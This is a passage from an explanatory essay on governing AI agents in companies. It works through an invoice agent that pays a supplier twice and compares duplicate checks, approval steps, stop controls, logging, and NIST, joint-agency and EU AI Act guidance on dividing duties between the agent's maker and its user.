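| The £10,000 limit | No | Harlow's usual monthly total, if the limit covered a whole month |
| DLP and prompt injection scans | No; there is no leak or hidden instruction | Facts about payments that neither tool is designed to use |
| A risk score for the agent | Probably not; this is its normal work | How often Harlow normally sends an invoice |
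| Tallam's check of the plan | Only with the right rule | Monday's payment, and that each invoice should be paid once |
| A duplicate check in the accounting software | Yes, if the invoice numbers match | The supplier, number and amount of every paid invoice |
| Matching payments to orders | Yes | That the company has already paid for this order in full |
| Approval by a second person | Perhaps | Monday's payment, shown beside the new request |

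The missing fact is in the accounts system, which most security tools never check. Even there, a search for identical invoice numbers misses the duplicate if the agent records the first invoice as "4471" and the scan as "INV-4471". Searching for the same supplier and amount would find it but might also flag a regular monthly charge. Matching invoices against the order is more reliable, because Harlow delivered the paper only once.

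A second payment is sometimes correct. If the bank rejected Monday's transfer, the company still owes Harlow £8,400, so the control must check both whether the agent sent the first payment and whether it arrived.

Two copies of the agent could also process the two invoices at the same moment, each checking the payment record before the other had updated it. The payment system can prevent a double payment by making a reference, called an idempotency key, from the supplier and invoice number and refusing a second payment with the same reference. This works only if the system first puts the invoice number in a standard format. Someone must also be able to release the reference when a bank rejects a payment.

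Insider controls would therefore limit the loss and show which agent made the payment, but they wouldn't prevent the payment. Tallam is right that checking each request by itself misses the problem, but the proposed system would also miss it unless somebody connected the system to the payment history and wrote a rule against paying an invoice twice. Accounts departments already have such rules because employees make the same mistake.

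*AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a design for governing AI across a company, gives a similar example from customer support. An agent finds the company's policy on a complaint, opens a case and drafts a reply. The model may have followed its instructions exactly, but the policy is out of date. Each kind of work needs its own checks, and a duplicate-payment rule would be no use here because the control would have to identify the current version of the policy.

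### Where the comparison with employees breaks down

Employees usually know that the company keeps logs, and some behave better because they could lose their jobs or be prosecuted. Pillar Security's *The new insider* points out that a company can't fire an agent, scare it or send it on a course. Warnings, disciplinary rules and security training are therefore less effective. Monitoring can still detect what an agent does, but the company shouldn't count on it as a deterrent. Programs that look for human motives, such as resentment after a missed promotion, will also find little in an agent. Pillar Security sells protection for AI systems, but its point doesn't depend on its product.

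A company can correct an agent in ways it can't correct a person, for example by removing a tool or changing the instructions for every copy at once. It can also test the agent on last year's invoices, with some duplicates mixed in, before giving it access to a bank account.

Accountability is harder to apply to an agent. An employee who pays an £8,400 invoice twice can explain the decision, sign a statement and face a disciplinary hearing. An agent can produce an explanation, but investigators can't rely on it, and the agent can't repay the money. Sign-offs and interviews therefore lose much of their value unless a named person answers for the agent's work. That person needs the authority to change or stop the agent, or they will be blamed for work they can't control.

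An agent's speed mainly weakens reviews done after the fact. A clerk might pay 60 invoices in a day, so an evening review could find a mistake after at most 60 payments. An agent that takes 20 seconds per invoice could make 1,440 payments in eight hours. The company could make the agent wait for a check after every 50 payments, which would restore some of the protection that a clerk's slowness provided.

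Copying an agent weakens limits on individual accounts. If a company allows an invoice agent to pay £50,000 a day and then runs 20 copies, each with its own limit, the copies can pay £1 million a day between them. The limit should cover all the copies together. If the copies share an identity, their combined activity also makes it harder to define normal behaviour.

Shared errors weaken the rule that a second person should check important work. Suppose a clerk misses 2% of duplicate invoices and a colleague, checking independently, misses 5% of those the clerk missed. Together they miss 0.1%, or one in 1,000. If an agent also misses 2% and is checked by a copy of itself that makes exactly the same mistakes, the pair still misses 2%, or one in 50. These invented figures show why Nadella says no model should verify its own work. Using a different model should help, though both models could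 misread the same blurred number. Ordinary software that checks for duplicates using the order record is less likely to fail for the same reason as the agent.

### What official bodies advise, and who has to do it

Official advice mostly extends existing controls to agents, so the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and their partners is close to the insider view. It also calls for human approval of costly or irreversible actions, which goes further than permissions do. Harlow's second payment might well require that approval, though the approver would need to see the first payment.

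The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long advised companies not to trust a request just because it comes from inside their network. Its zero trust model checks every access request against policy. This is a good rule for an agent on an office laptop, but both of Harlow's payments would pass that check.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, is more useful for the duplicate invoice. Its four functions are to govern, map, measure and manage risk. For the invoice agent, mapping would include recording that a supplier may send the same invoice twice. The company could measure how often the agent pays duplicates, manage the risk with an order check, and govern the work by naming who is responsible for it. The framework covers AI in general, so the company has to work out these details itself.

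The framework divides responsibility between supplier and customer, because risk can come from both the product and how it is used. The two may also measure risk differently. For example, a supplier might publish how often its agent resists hidden instructions, when the customer's accounts department wants to know how often the agent pays the same bill twice.

The joint guidance lets either a system's designers or its operators decide which actions need approval, so when one company makes the agent and another uses it, each could assume the other has decided.

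The EU's AI Act divides the duties more clearly, but only for high-risk systems. The maker must design the system so that people can oversee it, and must supply instructions. The company using it must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. A company that turns a general office agent into a high-risk system, perhaps by using it to rank job applicants, can take on the maker's duties too.

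An invoice agent probably falls outside those rules, so the company has to settle most of the division in its contract and its own procedures. A sensible arrangement follows from what each side can control:

| Task | The agent's maker | The company using it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Provide a way to hold an action until someone approves it | Decide which payments need approval, and by whom |
| Duplicate payments | Let outside software check a payment before the agent makes it | Supply the payment history and the rule |
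| Stopping the agent | Provide a stop control that works during a task | Name someone who may use it at any hour |
| Records | Log each tool call and let customers export the log | Keep the log and compare it with bank records |
| Faults | Tell customers what failed and whom it affected | Check past payments and contact suppliers |

Nadella writes that a model provider's assurances don't relieve its customers of responsibility for what the model does on their behalf. This is right about duplicate payments, because only the customer knows what it has already paid, though the position also suits a company that sells models. The provider, however, knows things that the customer can't easily discover. If it changes the model and the new version reads invoice numbers differently, the customer's accounts department needs to know before it makes the next payments.
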